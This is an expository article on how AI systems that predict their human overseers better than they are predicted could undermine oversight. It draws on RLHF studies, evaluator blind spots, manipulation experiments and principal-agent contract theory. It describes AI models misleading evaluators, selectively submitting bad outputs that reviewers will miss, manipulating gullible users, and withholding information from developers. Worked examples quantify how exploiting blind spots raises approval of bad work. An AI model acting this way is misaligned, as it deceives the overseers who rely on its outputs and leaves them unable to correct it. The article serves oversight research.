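# Human oversight of AI systems that predict their overseers better than they can be predicted

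## What it means for an AI to model its overseer better than the reverse

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it errs or threatens harm. An overseer is any person or body that judges, rewards, corrects or stops another agent. Examples include a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers, an engineer who approves an AI's code before it runs, and an agency that licenses a product. Overseers need not be experts in the work they oversee. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), an analysis of threats to such oversight, allows for people trained only to recognise an AI's failures, and for teams that share the job.

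Overseers usually have some understanding of the party they oversee. A manager who spot-checks expense claims has a fair idea of how people pad them and what they will try next once they learn that she checks the taxi receipts. An AI reverses this relationship when it predicts how its evaluators will judge, what they will miss and how they will react more accurately than they predict its behaviour.

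### How human judgments train and check models

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then use human judgments to shape what it produces. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of the model's outputs or pick the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model until its outputs score well. They need the reward model because having people rate every output generated in training would cost too much.

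RLHF already involves building a model of the overseer and training the AI against it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a hurried human evaluator approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Approval is a proxy for correctness, and the reward score is a proxy for approval, so the score inherits the evaluator's mistakes. For a programming task, the team found that their evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs. They built a training reward that roughly imitated this, giving a program full marks if it passed the two simplest tests in the set. This crude rule agreed with a human verdict almost as well as a second human did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

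A blind spot is a class of cases that an evaluator misjudges systematically, so that another party can learn where it lies. For example, an evaluator may consistently accept programs that pass simple tests but fail on large inputs. Missing one bad answer in ten because of random lapses of attention is not a blind spot. AI judges have blind spots too, and they can share them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three AI judges from more than one model family all accepted the same 16.4% of a set of wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Requiring all three to approve would still let through about one wrong program in six.

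People also judge models after training, when developers test them and outsiders audit the developers' evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such audit, of Google DeepMind's written argument that its models could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own aims. One objection was that the argument assumed, without demonstrating, that people would oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees. The reviewers pointed to the company's own tests, in which models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

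### Knowing more, doing better, predicting better

An AI may be "ahead of" its overseer because it knows facts she lacks, is more capable at the task, or predicts her better than she predicts it. Any of these can occur without the others, but people often use the phrase without specifying which they mean.

The simplest asymmetry between an AI and its overseer is a gap in knowledge. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an AI that has inspected a situation its human supervisor cannot assess directly. The AI privately knows how good its proposed action is, and the human privately knows what she wants. The two are on the same team, so the AI has no motive to exploit her, but harm can still occur, even if neither predicts the other better. In a range of cases, the AI knows that its action is harmful and that a shutdown would help, but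 the human relies on her prior expectations and chooses not to check.

A chess program can play well without modelling its particular opponent. The standard minimax procedure looks for the move that does best against the opponent's best reply. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that this procedure assumes the opponent uses the same knowledge as the program. Opponent modelling, which exploits a particular player's weaknesses, is a separate technique, and a program can do without it even when information is hidden. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for a chess variant in which each player sees only part of the board. Obscuro tracks the positions consistent with what it has seen and computes an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side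 gains by deviating alone. It reasons about what an opponent could know, which lets it bluff, but it has no model of the particular person it is playing.

Superhuman chess programs predict human moves less accurately than a program trained to do so. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) found that versions of Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched human players' moves 33–41% of the time. Maia, a program the researchers trained on human games, reached over 52%. Adding the look-ahead search that makes engines strong lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has since raised the figure for human moves to 57.1%. The same network design, trained for strength instead, added over 100 points of Elo rating (the standard chess scale) to a leading engine. So one design can be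 used either to predict people or to play well, but it has to be trained for each. Playing strength does help some with prediction, since people often play good moves, and the strongest Stockfish version was generally the best at predicting even weak players.

A weak player can beat a much stronger one by predicting its moves well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. An ordinary Go program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent plays as it would. The attacker instead used KataGo's own network to forecast KataGo's replies, and so found positions in which KataGo blunders. The accuracy of the forecast mattered a great deal. When KataGo used a little search,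 one version of the attack won 88% of games by simulating KataGo's whole decision procedure, but only 15% with a rougher model that left out the search.

That attacker could query a copy of its victim on any position, any number of times, and the victim never changed. Few agents have this advantage over a human overseer. Nobody has such a copy of a person, although a reward model is a step towards one.

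In practice the gaps reinforce one another. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tested language models that had to work with a partner. One of them, DeepSeek, predicted the type of its partner's next action more accurately when it had more information, improving from 27.9% without context to 49.0% with the fullest context. This is also a reason to check which gap an oversight experiment has created. Many studies create a gap in knowledge by letting an AI argue before a judge who cannot see the source text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a strong model against less capable judges. It recorded the judges' prior beliefs but gave the model neither those beliefs nor the answers. Neither design tests what happens when the AI has a good model of the judge.

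### Modelling asymmetry

Modelling asymmetry means that one party predicts the other's choices more accurately than the other predicts its choices. Comparing their accuracy requires specifying which choices each predicts. For example, the AI might predict the overseer's verdicts on a certain kind of code, while the overseer predicts what code the AI will submit.

Raw percentages make a poor comparison when the choices differ in kind. Matching 57% of chess moves is impressive, because most positions offer dozens of legal moves; getting 54% right between two options is close to guessing. One simple correction measures how much of the distance between chance and perfection a predictor covers:

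skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The asymmetry favours the AI on the stated choices if its skill at predicting the overseer exceeds the overseer's skill at predicting it.

People's ability to predict algorithms varies widely. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants were right 85% of the time (a skill of 0.70) when the algorithm used a single familiar concept and applied it much as a person would. For the other algorithms, they averaged 54% (a skill of 0.08). The algorithm's complexity made little difference. For example, participants could predict a large language model that ranked posts by writing quality, but mostly failed to predict a rule that counted commas.

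Suppose now that an AI predicts an overseer's approve-or-reject verdicts 70% of the time where guessing would give 50%, a skill of 0.40. If she reads its behaviour as well as those participants read the familiar rankings, the asymmetry runs in her favour. If she reads it as they read the others, it runs against her. The same AI and the same overseer can stand in both relations on the same day, in different kinds of work. (An algorithm that ranks posts does not change its ranking because someone has predicted it, so real overseers may do worse than these figures suggest.)

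Good performance at a task also doesn't show how well a system predicts people at that task. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) had small decision models perform classic psychology experiments and predict how human participants had performed. On a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without notice, a model called Nox made the most correct choices of the seven open models but predicted human choices worse than a uniform guess would. On a task about when to explore an unfamiliar option, Nox came first at both performing the task and predicting people. The card-sorting result depended partly on how Hou turned the models' probabilities into actions. When every model took its most probable option, the best predictor of humans also sorted best.

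An AI's written reasoning may not show how well it models its overseer. In the partner experiments, DeepSeek mentioned its partner in practically every planning step, more than any other model, yet its predictions were among the least accurate. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, the strongest planner ranked near the bottom at predicting its partner.

### What a better prediction is worth

Suppose an evaluator misses 10% of bad outputs, and an agent has 1,000 bad outputs it could submit. If the agent cannot tell which ones she will miss, it can only submit them all or pick at random, and 10% of what it submits gets through.

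Now give the agent an imperfect model of her. It flags 80% of the outputs that she would miss, wrongly flags 5% of those that she would catch, and submits only what it has flagged. Of the 100 she would miss, it submits 80. Of the 900 she would catch, it submits 45. She sees 125 bad outputs and passes 80 of them:

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%

The evaluator is as accurate as before, and only the mix of outputs that reaches her has changed. Anyone who tested her on an unselected batch of bad outputs would again measure a 10% miss rate, and might certify her because of it. The number of bad outputs she misses has fallen from 100 to 80, but the number she catches has fallen from 900 to 45, so an overseer who relies on catches as a warning sign has lost nearly all of them. To achieve this, the agent has to discard seven of every eight bad drafts.

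Improving the evaluator helps less than one might hope. If she halves her miss rate to 5%, the share that gets through is still 46%. If her miss rate stays at 10% but the agent wrongly flags 20% of the outputs she would catch, the share drops to 31%. If her misses are random, the agent can't learn to predict them, so it flags the outputs she would miss and those she would catch at the same rate, and the share falls to 10%.

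The 64% also depends on the overseer not predicting which kinds of output the agent will hold back and which it will send. If she knew, she could distrust the ones it sent or check them twice.

### Exploitation on purpose and exploitation by selection

The agent in the example may be scheming, meaning that it represents the evaluator's likely verdict and uses that to choose its output. But the same pattern can arise without any such representation. If developers repeatedly generate many outputs, keep those the evaluator approves, and adjust the model towards them, the only bad outputs that survive each round are those in her blind spot.

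*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) states that if wrong outputs can satisfy an AI judge, "selection will find those outputs". It also tests a defence in which the judge must write down its own answer before seeing the candidate's, so that the candidate can't win by presentation. Under this defence, optimisation converged on the judge's own answer, including its mistakes, and the scores looked excellent throughout.

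Selection can even produce behaviour that looks targeted. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Nobody had told the model to look for these cues, but the researchers had written them to suggest gullibility, and real users may be harder to tell apart. When the model could reason on a private scratchpad, its reasoning showed some strategic manipulation, but mostly it was distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. It is hard to say whether such a model is predicting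 its users or has only been shaped by selection.

The distinction between planned and unplanned exploitation still matters for detection. Wen and colleagues draw a related distinction between misleading behaviour that developers deliberately plant in a model and misleading behaviour that ordinary RLHF produces unintentionally. In their programming task, RLHF raised human approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed correctness. A probe of the model's internal states that finds planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on the unintended kind. An overseer who looks only for signs that a model is plotting may therefore miss exploitation that training produced unintentionally.

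An accurate model of the evaluator is not harmful in itself. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that developers model what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour, to interpret their feedback correctly when those beliefs are wrong. Such a model becomes a problem when the AI understands its overseer better than the overseer understands it, and the oversight depends on the AI not having that advantage.

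This asymmetry may undermine some assumptions and methods that oversight relies on. Economists' models of contracts, for instance, assume that whoever sets the terms can foresee how the other side will respond. Training on human approval may also yield a human simulator, a model that answers with what its evaluator would believe instead of what it knows. A further question is which checks still work against an agent that knows exactly how the overseer will judge, and under what conditions.

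## How well AI systems predict human judgments

Modelling asymmetry threatens oversight only if AI systems can predict the people who judge them. The evidence that they can is strong for simple choices in laboratory games, fairly strong for grading against clear criteria, weaker for matters of taste, and thin for a particular person's preferences. The asymmetry also depends on how well people predict AI. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes experiments in which players who knew they faced ChatGPT expected it to be self-serving and cooperated less.

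### Steering people with a model of their choices

Machines have used predictions of people's choices to win games since the 1950s, when Claude Shannon built one that won a guessing game by finding patterns in its opponent's choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) went further and used predictions to steer people. They first trained a small neural network to predict the next choice of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network, because training it on real people would have taken far too many rounds. They tested the adversary on people only at the end.

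In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which squares would pay out. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply reward one more often. Its 157 players still chose the square it favoured 70% of the time, against the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. In simulations, the adversary did this by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick it, so the player rarely saw them. The adversary needed the right model of the player to succeed. One trained against a standard learning algorithm got its favoured square chosen only 58% of the time when the researchers ran it against their model of human players.

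In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and had no information about how the current player was doing. Players averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people tend to make more mistakes. In a third game, players invested money and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply once players trusted it.

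These adversaries controlled what the players experienced, including their pay, whereas an AI under review usually controls only the work it submits. The games were also very simple. The first two offered two options per turn, and in the third, players decided only how much of a fixed sum to invest. But the experiments show that a model trained on some people's ordinary behaviour can be good enough to manipulate other people. *Attractor Inversion*, a follow-up that analyses such adversaries with a much simpler model of the player, concludes that the adversaries shift a person's overall tendencies instead of manipulating one choice at a time.

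### Centaur and the limits of next-choice prediction

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a separate model for each game. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a single model, Centaur, that covers many tasks. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on over ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They set aside the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

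The measure was negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, existing cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. In terms of probability, Centaur typically gave people's actual choices about 64%, and the cognitive models gave them about 57%. Centaur's lead was moderate, but it led in all but one of the experiments compared. It also handled tasks that were absent from its training, such as a game with three options when its training included similar games only with two options or more than three.

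The only information Centaur has about a participant is her earlier choices in the same session, which it can use to adapt its predictions to her. Binz and colleagues list individual differences among the gaps in their data.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. If the better of two options changes halfway through a game, a model that always expects a player to repeat her last choice will be right on most turns, but it may never switch when it plays by itself. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in such a game better than Llama did, but adapted less well when it ran on its own, and in some runs it never adapted at all. It also failed to reproduce the way people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported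 human-like exploration in their own simulations of that task, so whether Centaur explores as people do remains unsettled. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories built on Centaur's simulated participants can carry over to real people, which gives the simulations some support.

How much this matters depends on the AI's goal. An AI needs to predict only an evaluator's next choice to guess whether she will approve a given output, but to plan a long series of interactions, as the adversary in the investment game did, it needs a model that keeps behaving like her for many steps. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a different criticism, that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. That is a serious fault in a theory of the mind, but an AI could exploit an evaluator's behaviour without one.

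### Agreement between AI judges and people

Studies in which an AI judge and human evaluators assess the same outputs are closer to oversight than tasks that involve choosing between squares. Many report Cohen's kappa (κ), which has the same form as the skill measure above but replaces "chance" with the agreement expected by accident, given how often each judge gives each verdict. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than accident, and 1 means it is perfect.

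AI judges agree closely with people when the grading criteria are clear. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave factual answers the same grade as human annotators in 90–93% of cases (κ of 0.82–0.88). In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge deciding whether a response broke a specific rule matched people 86.7% of the time (κ of 0.71), almost as often as people matched one another (88.9%, κ of 0.76).

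Judgments of taste are harder for AI systems to predict. On proposed improvements to user interfaces, *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a κ of at most 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and people and 0.59 for the newer GPT-5.5, compared with 0.72 among experts. The weakest result comes from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), where an AI judge's scores for 60 written answers had a correlation of only 0.34 with human scores. But the AI and human scores typically differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale, so they may have been too bunched together for a high correlation.

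Data on human judgments seems to improve predictions of those judgments more than extra AI judges do. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), one small model trained on human preferences predicted people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers better than a majority vote of eight general-purpose AI judges. For privacy judgments, *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that leading AI judges came closer to carefully checked labels when they could see how people had judged another response to the same prompt. RLHF supplies large amounts of this kind of data.

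An AI can agree closely with an evaluator without being able to predict her mistakes. Suppose the earlier evaluator, who misses 10% of bad outputs, passes every good one. A judge that labels every output correctly will agree with her on 95% of an even mix of good and bad outputs, for a κ of 0.90. That is higher than every figure above, even though the judge predicts none of her mistakes. An AI has to predict those mistakes to exploit her, and these agreement figures do not measure that ability separately.

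### Where predictions of evaluators fail

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for cases where models misjudge what people prefer. They wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models, which included reward models and AI judges, disagreed with the majority verdict in 39.4% of comparisons.

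Reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, but on over half of those that tested jargon or vagueness, which is worse than chance. AI judges chose the flattering answer 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The researchers built the pairs to isolate biases, so the 39.4% figure is not a general error rate. Newer models may also do better.

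Some of these errors may have come from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators picked that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned slight preferences like this into strong ones. An AI that learns from such a reward model will learn its errors, which only partly overlap with those of the overseer's evaluators. This gives the overseer some protection, since the AI may fill its answers with jargon that her evaluators dislike.

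Developers may find it hard to tell how good their model of the evaluators is. *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats accuracy on a general test as necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 10% of the human preferences in a reward model's training data, and the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Wu also questions whether evaluators have stable judgments to predict. He asked 50 annotators to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and some praised the response they had rejected.

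Wu did not test whether annotators who miss a swap are also likely to choose differently next time. But his annotators matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is close to chance. If such disagreement is random, no AI can predict a single label much better than that.

Instability in an evaluator's verdicts protects her only to the extent that it is random. If her verdict depends on wording or framing, an AI that controls the framing can influence it, which may be easier than predicting a settled opinion. AI judges can be even easier to sway. When Wu used explicit social pressure to get them to change their verdicts, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials.

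### Persuading people without modelling individuals

AI systems have become very persuasive, but this may not mean that they are good at reading individuals. Studies conflict on how much personalising a message helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two of them. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, while Hackenburg's team (2025) found only small gains from personalisation and larger ones from including more facts. Even a large gain would show only that an AI can use a profile it is given, not that it can work one out from a person's behaviour.

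In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on policy by text chat. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The researchers had prompted it to persuade by providing information, and the amount of information it gave appears to explain most of its advantage. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

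The AI could still respond to what each person wrote, so the study does not rule out some modelling of individuals. But making many claims may substitute for this modelling. As the researchers note, a longer list is more likely to include an argument that appeals to the listener. If it does, the AI doesn't need to know in advance which argument that will be.

The study also found that the proportion of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up. Evaluators could share this weakness, though people whose job is to check claims should do better than these survey participants. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this does little to protect oversight, because an evaluator's approval takes effect immediately.

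### Average evaluators and shared blind spots

Predicting a particular person's preferences is harder than predicting what people generally prefer. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of good answers, one meeting a specific user's needs and the other written to ignore them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the suitable answer 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. This overstates how well it predicted individuals, because by default the models saw no information about the user. Ma and colleagues therefore attribute the models' success to the overlap between personal and general preferences. Models fine-tuned for personalisation did worse, at 49–68%, though they were small and had only one question per user to work from.

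An AI may not need to predict individuals. The adversary that chose when the rare shapes appeared had no information about the individual player and still caused more errors, because people tend to make mistakes at similar points.

Suppose that each of three evaluators misses 10% of bad outputs. Half of these misses fall in a class that all three miss, such as programs that fail only on large inputs, and the other half differ from person to person. If all three must approve an output, they will catch nearly all of one another's individual misses, and the share of bad outputs that gets through will fall from 10% to about 5%, as long as the AI isn't choosing outputs to exploit their errors. But an AI that has learned the shared class and submits bad outputs only from it will get all of them approved.

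RLHF makes errors that annotators share easier to learn than individual ones, because developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled judgments of many people. Individual errors tend to average out in the pool, while errors that most annotators make remain. This may partly explain why training raised approval without raising correctness in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Adding annotators does little to reduce shared errors unless the new annotators miss different things.

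## What principal-agent theory assumes the principal can foresee

An AI gains from knowing its evaluators' blind spots only if its rewards make exploiting them worthwhile. Economists have a well-developed theory of how to reward someone whose work nobody can watch. They call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The theory assumes that the principal can predict the agent extremely well, even though the agent may know much that the principal doesn't.

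### The hidden-action model

*Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) starts from the standard model, in which the principal offers a contract that ties the agent's pay to the result. The agent accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, he decides how hard to work, and the principal cannot see how hard he works. She pays him once the result is known.

She wants the contract that leaves her the most after paying him, subject to two constraints. He must expect to do at least as well by accepting as by walking away. And the action she wants must be the one he would choose for himself:

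expected pay from that action − its cost ≥ expected pay from any other action − its cost

To write down this second constraint, the principal must know every action the agent could take, what each one costs him, and how likely each is to produce each result. She also assumes that he will choose whatever is best for him. She never sees him work, but she can work out what he will do by solving his choice problem herself. He therefore knows what he did and she does not, but he is no better at predicting her than she is at predicting him. In a related version, which economists use to study regulators and firms with hidden costs, the agent's type is hidden instead of his action, but the principal still knows which types exist and how common they are.

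Suppose a task succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works hard, which costs him 10, and 40% of the time if he doesn't, which costs him nothing. The principal pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. He works hard if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, so b ≥ 25

With a bonus of 25, the agent expects to earn 20 for work that costs him 10. (At exactly 25 he is indifferent between working and slacking, and economists usually assume that he then does what the principal wants.) The remaining 10 is an information rent, the gain a better-informed party keeps because the other cannot observe its type or actions. If the principal could see him work, she could pay him just 10.

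The rent also depends on her being unable to fine him. If she paid him 15 for success and fined him 10 for failure, the difference would still be 25, so he would still work hard, but his expected gain would be zero.

### An action missing from the list

Suppose the agent can also fake success at a cost of 1, and a fake passes inspection 95% of the time. With a bonus of 25, faking earns him 0.95 × 25 − 1 = 22.75 on average, more than twice his gain from honest work.

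Raising the bonus makes this worse, because the advantage of faking over working hard is 0.15b + 9, which grows with the bonus b. Since that advantage is positive at every bonus, no bonus for passing inspection will get him to work hard. If she cuts the bonus below about 1.8, he stops faking and slacks instead.

The principal's records may not alert her, since she expected 80% of tasks to succeed and now sees 95% pass. If a real success is worth 100 to her, she expected to net 60 per task. If the passes are all worthless fakes, she instead loses 23.75 per task. The rise in passes roughly corresponds to the extra approval that training produced in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

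If the principal had foreseen faking, she could, for example, have added a second inspection and withheld the bonus for any fakes it exposed. If it exposed 54% of the fakes that passed the first inspection, faking would be slightly less profitable than honest work. The agent was perfectly rational in both versions of the example, and the contract failed because her list of the actions he could take was incomplete.

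### What contract theory says about unawareness

A principal who suspected that faking was possible would be uncertain, and could assign it a probability and pay for some checks. *Unawareness and Contracts* (Zhao, 2010) distinguishes this uncertainty from unawareness, in which a person doesn't know something and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. One of the paper's examples is a car buyer who never considers that the dealer might secretly change the car's specification.

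In most contract models with unawareness, the agent is the unaware party. In von Thadden and Zhao's model, a worker doesn't realise that he has a choice about some part of his job, such as how carefully he maintains his tools, so he follows habit. If his habit is close to what his employer wants, she leaves the matter out of the contract, because mentioning it would make him weigh the effort against the reward, and she would then have to pay for incentives. She explains the choice only if his habit is far from what she wants. By the same logic, a rule against a particular shortcut can teach an agent that the shortcut exists, though this matters little if the agent already foresees more than whoever writes the rules.

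Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, considers a firm owner hiring a manager who has never thought about product recalls. The owner can hire him for less if she doesn't mention recalls and pays him the minimum when one happens. If she does mention them, she can tie his pay to them, which is useful because a recall is evidence of how hard he worked. She does best to mention events that are unlikely but highly informative about effort. As Auster notes, Filiz-Ozbay (2012) had earlier studied an insurer that knows of risks its customer has never considered. There is no hidden effort in that setting, so disclosure affects only what the customer will accept.

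Modelling oversight of a more capable AI requires the reverse case, in which the agent knows of options that the principal has never considered. *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2023) studies an expert who decides which options to reveal before the principal decides which to permit. Its formulas can be applied to a purchasing manager who will learn which machine suits the next job. His preferred price is equally likely to be anything from €1 million to €2 million, and his boss always wants to spend €100,000 less. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal price. If she knew every machine on the market, she would let him spend up to €1.8 million. He does better by telling her about every machine except those between roughly €1.717 million and €1.883 million, provided she doesn't already know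 of one in that range. She then approves everything up to €1.717 million, plus the machine at €1.883 million, because it is as close to her ideal limit of €1.8 million as the one at €1.717 million.

In the model, the agent never lies to the principal. In a separate study, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors, and less knowledgeable investors reported smaller menus of products that they saw as more extreme. The data are self-reported, but they fit the model. Ignorance may also reinforce itself. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) finds in a related model that less aware investors delegate more to a financial expert, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware.

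Whether an agent volunteers information depends on what the principal has overlooked. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who hasn't thought of some of the costs her supplier might have. If she has overlooked only high costs, a supplier with those costs will tell her, since she would otherwise offer too little for him to accept, but no supplier will speak up if she has overlooked only low costs. An AI that finds a task far easier than its developers imagine could have a similar reason to keep quiet, if it gains from their low expectations.

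The boss in Auster and Pavoni's model does have one good protection, since the manager may buy only machines she has approved. If she listed only forbidden machines, he could buy any she had never heard of, and he would have no reason to tell her about them. The two kinds of list are equivalent only if she knows all the options. But an approved list works only for actions she can observe or block. A developer can restrict which commands an AI may run, but restricting how the AI arrives at an answer that looks right is much harder.

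The boss can also let the manager propose new machines once he knows what the job needs. Auster and Pavoni give conditions under which adding this option to a given list always benefits her. But the manager may then reveal less at the start, so that he can choose later what to propose.

### Filling the gaps in a contract

A contract that specified the agent's reward for every action in every situation would leave no gaps to exploit. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that such contracts generally can't be written, and neither can complete reward functions for AI. People can't think of everything, and they can't always measure or enforce what they do think of.

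"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that developers reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it, because law and custom supply the terms that her contract leaves out. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed.

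Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against taking them. This would help with vases, but it also requires the AI to predict human judgments well, which is the ability that creates modelling asymmetry. An AI that treats predicted condemnation as a reason not to act would be safer for having this ability. If the AI responds only to penalties that people actually impose, it can use the same ability to predict which actions they will fail to notice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that a robot may withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward.

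### The dispute over smarter agents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, and some seek influence for themselves, until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this didn't fit what economists know about delegation. Economists have found that many things make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who coordinate with one another, but he says greater intelligence in agents is not one of them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, whom he calls "infinitely smart", and the rents those agents earn are still modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse on average with more capable ones. He puts the burden of argument on anyone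 who thinks AI is different.

Hanson's argument assumes that Christiano's scenario requires enormous rents, but Christiano doesn't think it does. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for a long time and later use the influence they had accumulated to do the damage. A rent measures what an agent gains from a job, not how it uses those gains.

The premise about infinitely smart agents is true only in the narrow sense that such an agent chooses perfectly from a list of actions the economist wrote. A real intelligent agent can also think of actions that nobody listed, which is how the bonus contract failed. A reader's comment on a reply to Hanson adds that models in which every agent is perfectly rational can't show what happens as agents become smarter. Economists may have found no problem because nobody had modelled one.

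That reply, Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), disputes a different premise. Armstrong points out that advisers have often deposed child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, took the boy's throne and probably had him killed. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, aged about ten, had reigned for 36 days when his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's case depends entirely on institutions or rivals that can stop powerful agents from abusing their position. Another reader objected that Armstrong had chosen his examples selectively, and that it would be more useful to compare how often child and adult rulers lose their thrones.

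Armstrong is right that most contract theory assumes enforcement, but enforcement would not have protected the principal in the bonus example. A court that enforced her contract as written would have made her pay for the fakes. Even if the law punished fraud, somebody would have to discover it first. The hope that people will stop using AI systems they can't hold to their terms has the same problem, since people would have to notice that the terms had been broken.

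Hanson also claimed that economists had already modelled perfectly rational agents working for principals with bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to reason or foresee, and had found no huge extra rents. When a critic asked him to name some of these models, he offered search results and three papers, including Chen and Zhao (2013), *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*. The critic replied that all three limited either the agent's rationality alone or both parties' equally. Models with a less rational principal do exist, but they are rare. In Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008), either party may be unaware of some actions, and either may be surprised after signing. By early 2020, an extensive search that included asking several contract theorists had found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party.

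The later models by Auster and Pavoni and by Francetich and Schipper give the agent greater awareness, and the agent sometimes profits from it. They don't settle the dispute, because the principal in both still specifies exactly what she is buying or permitting, so the agent cannot take a ruinous action that she did not foresee.

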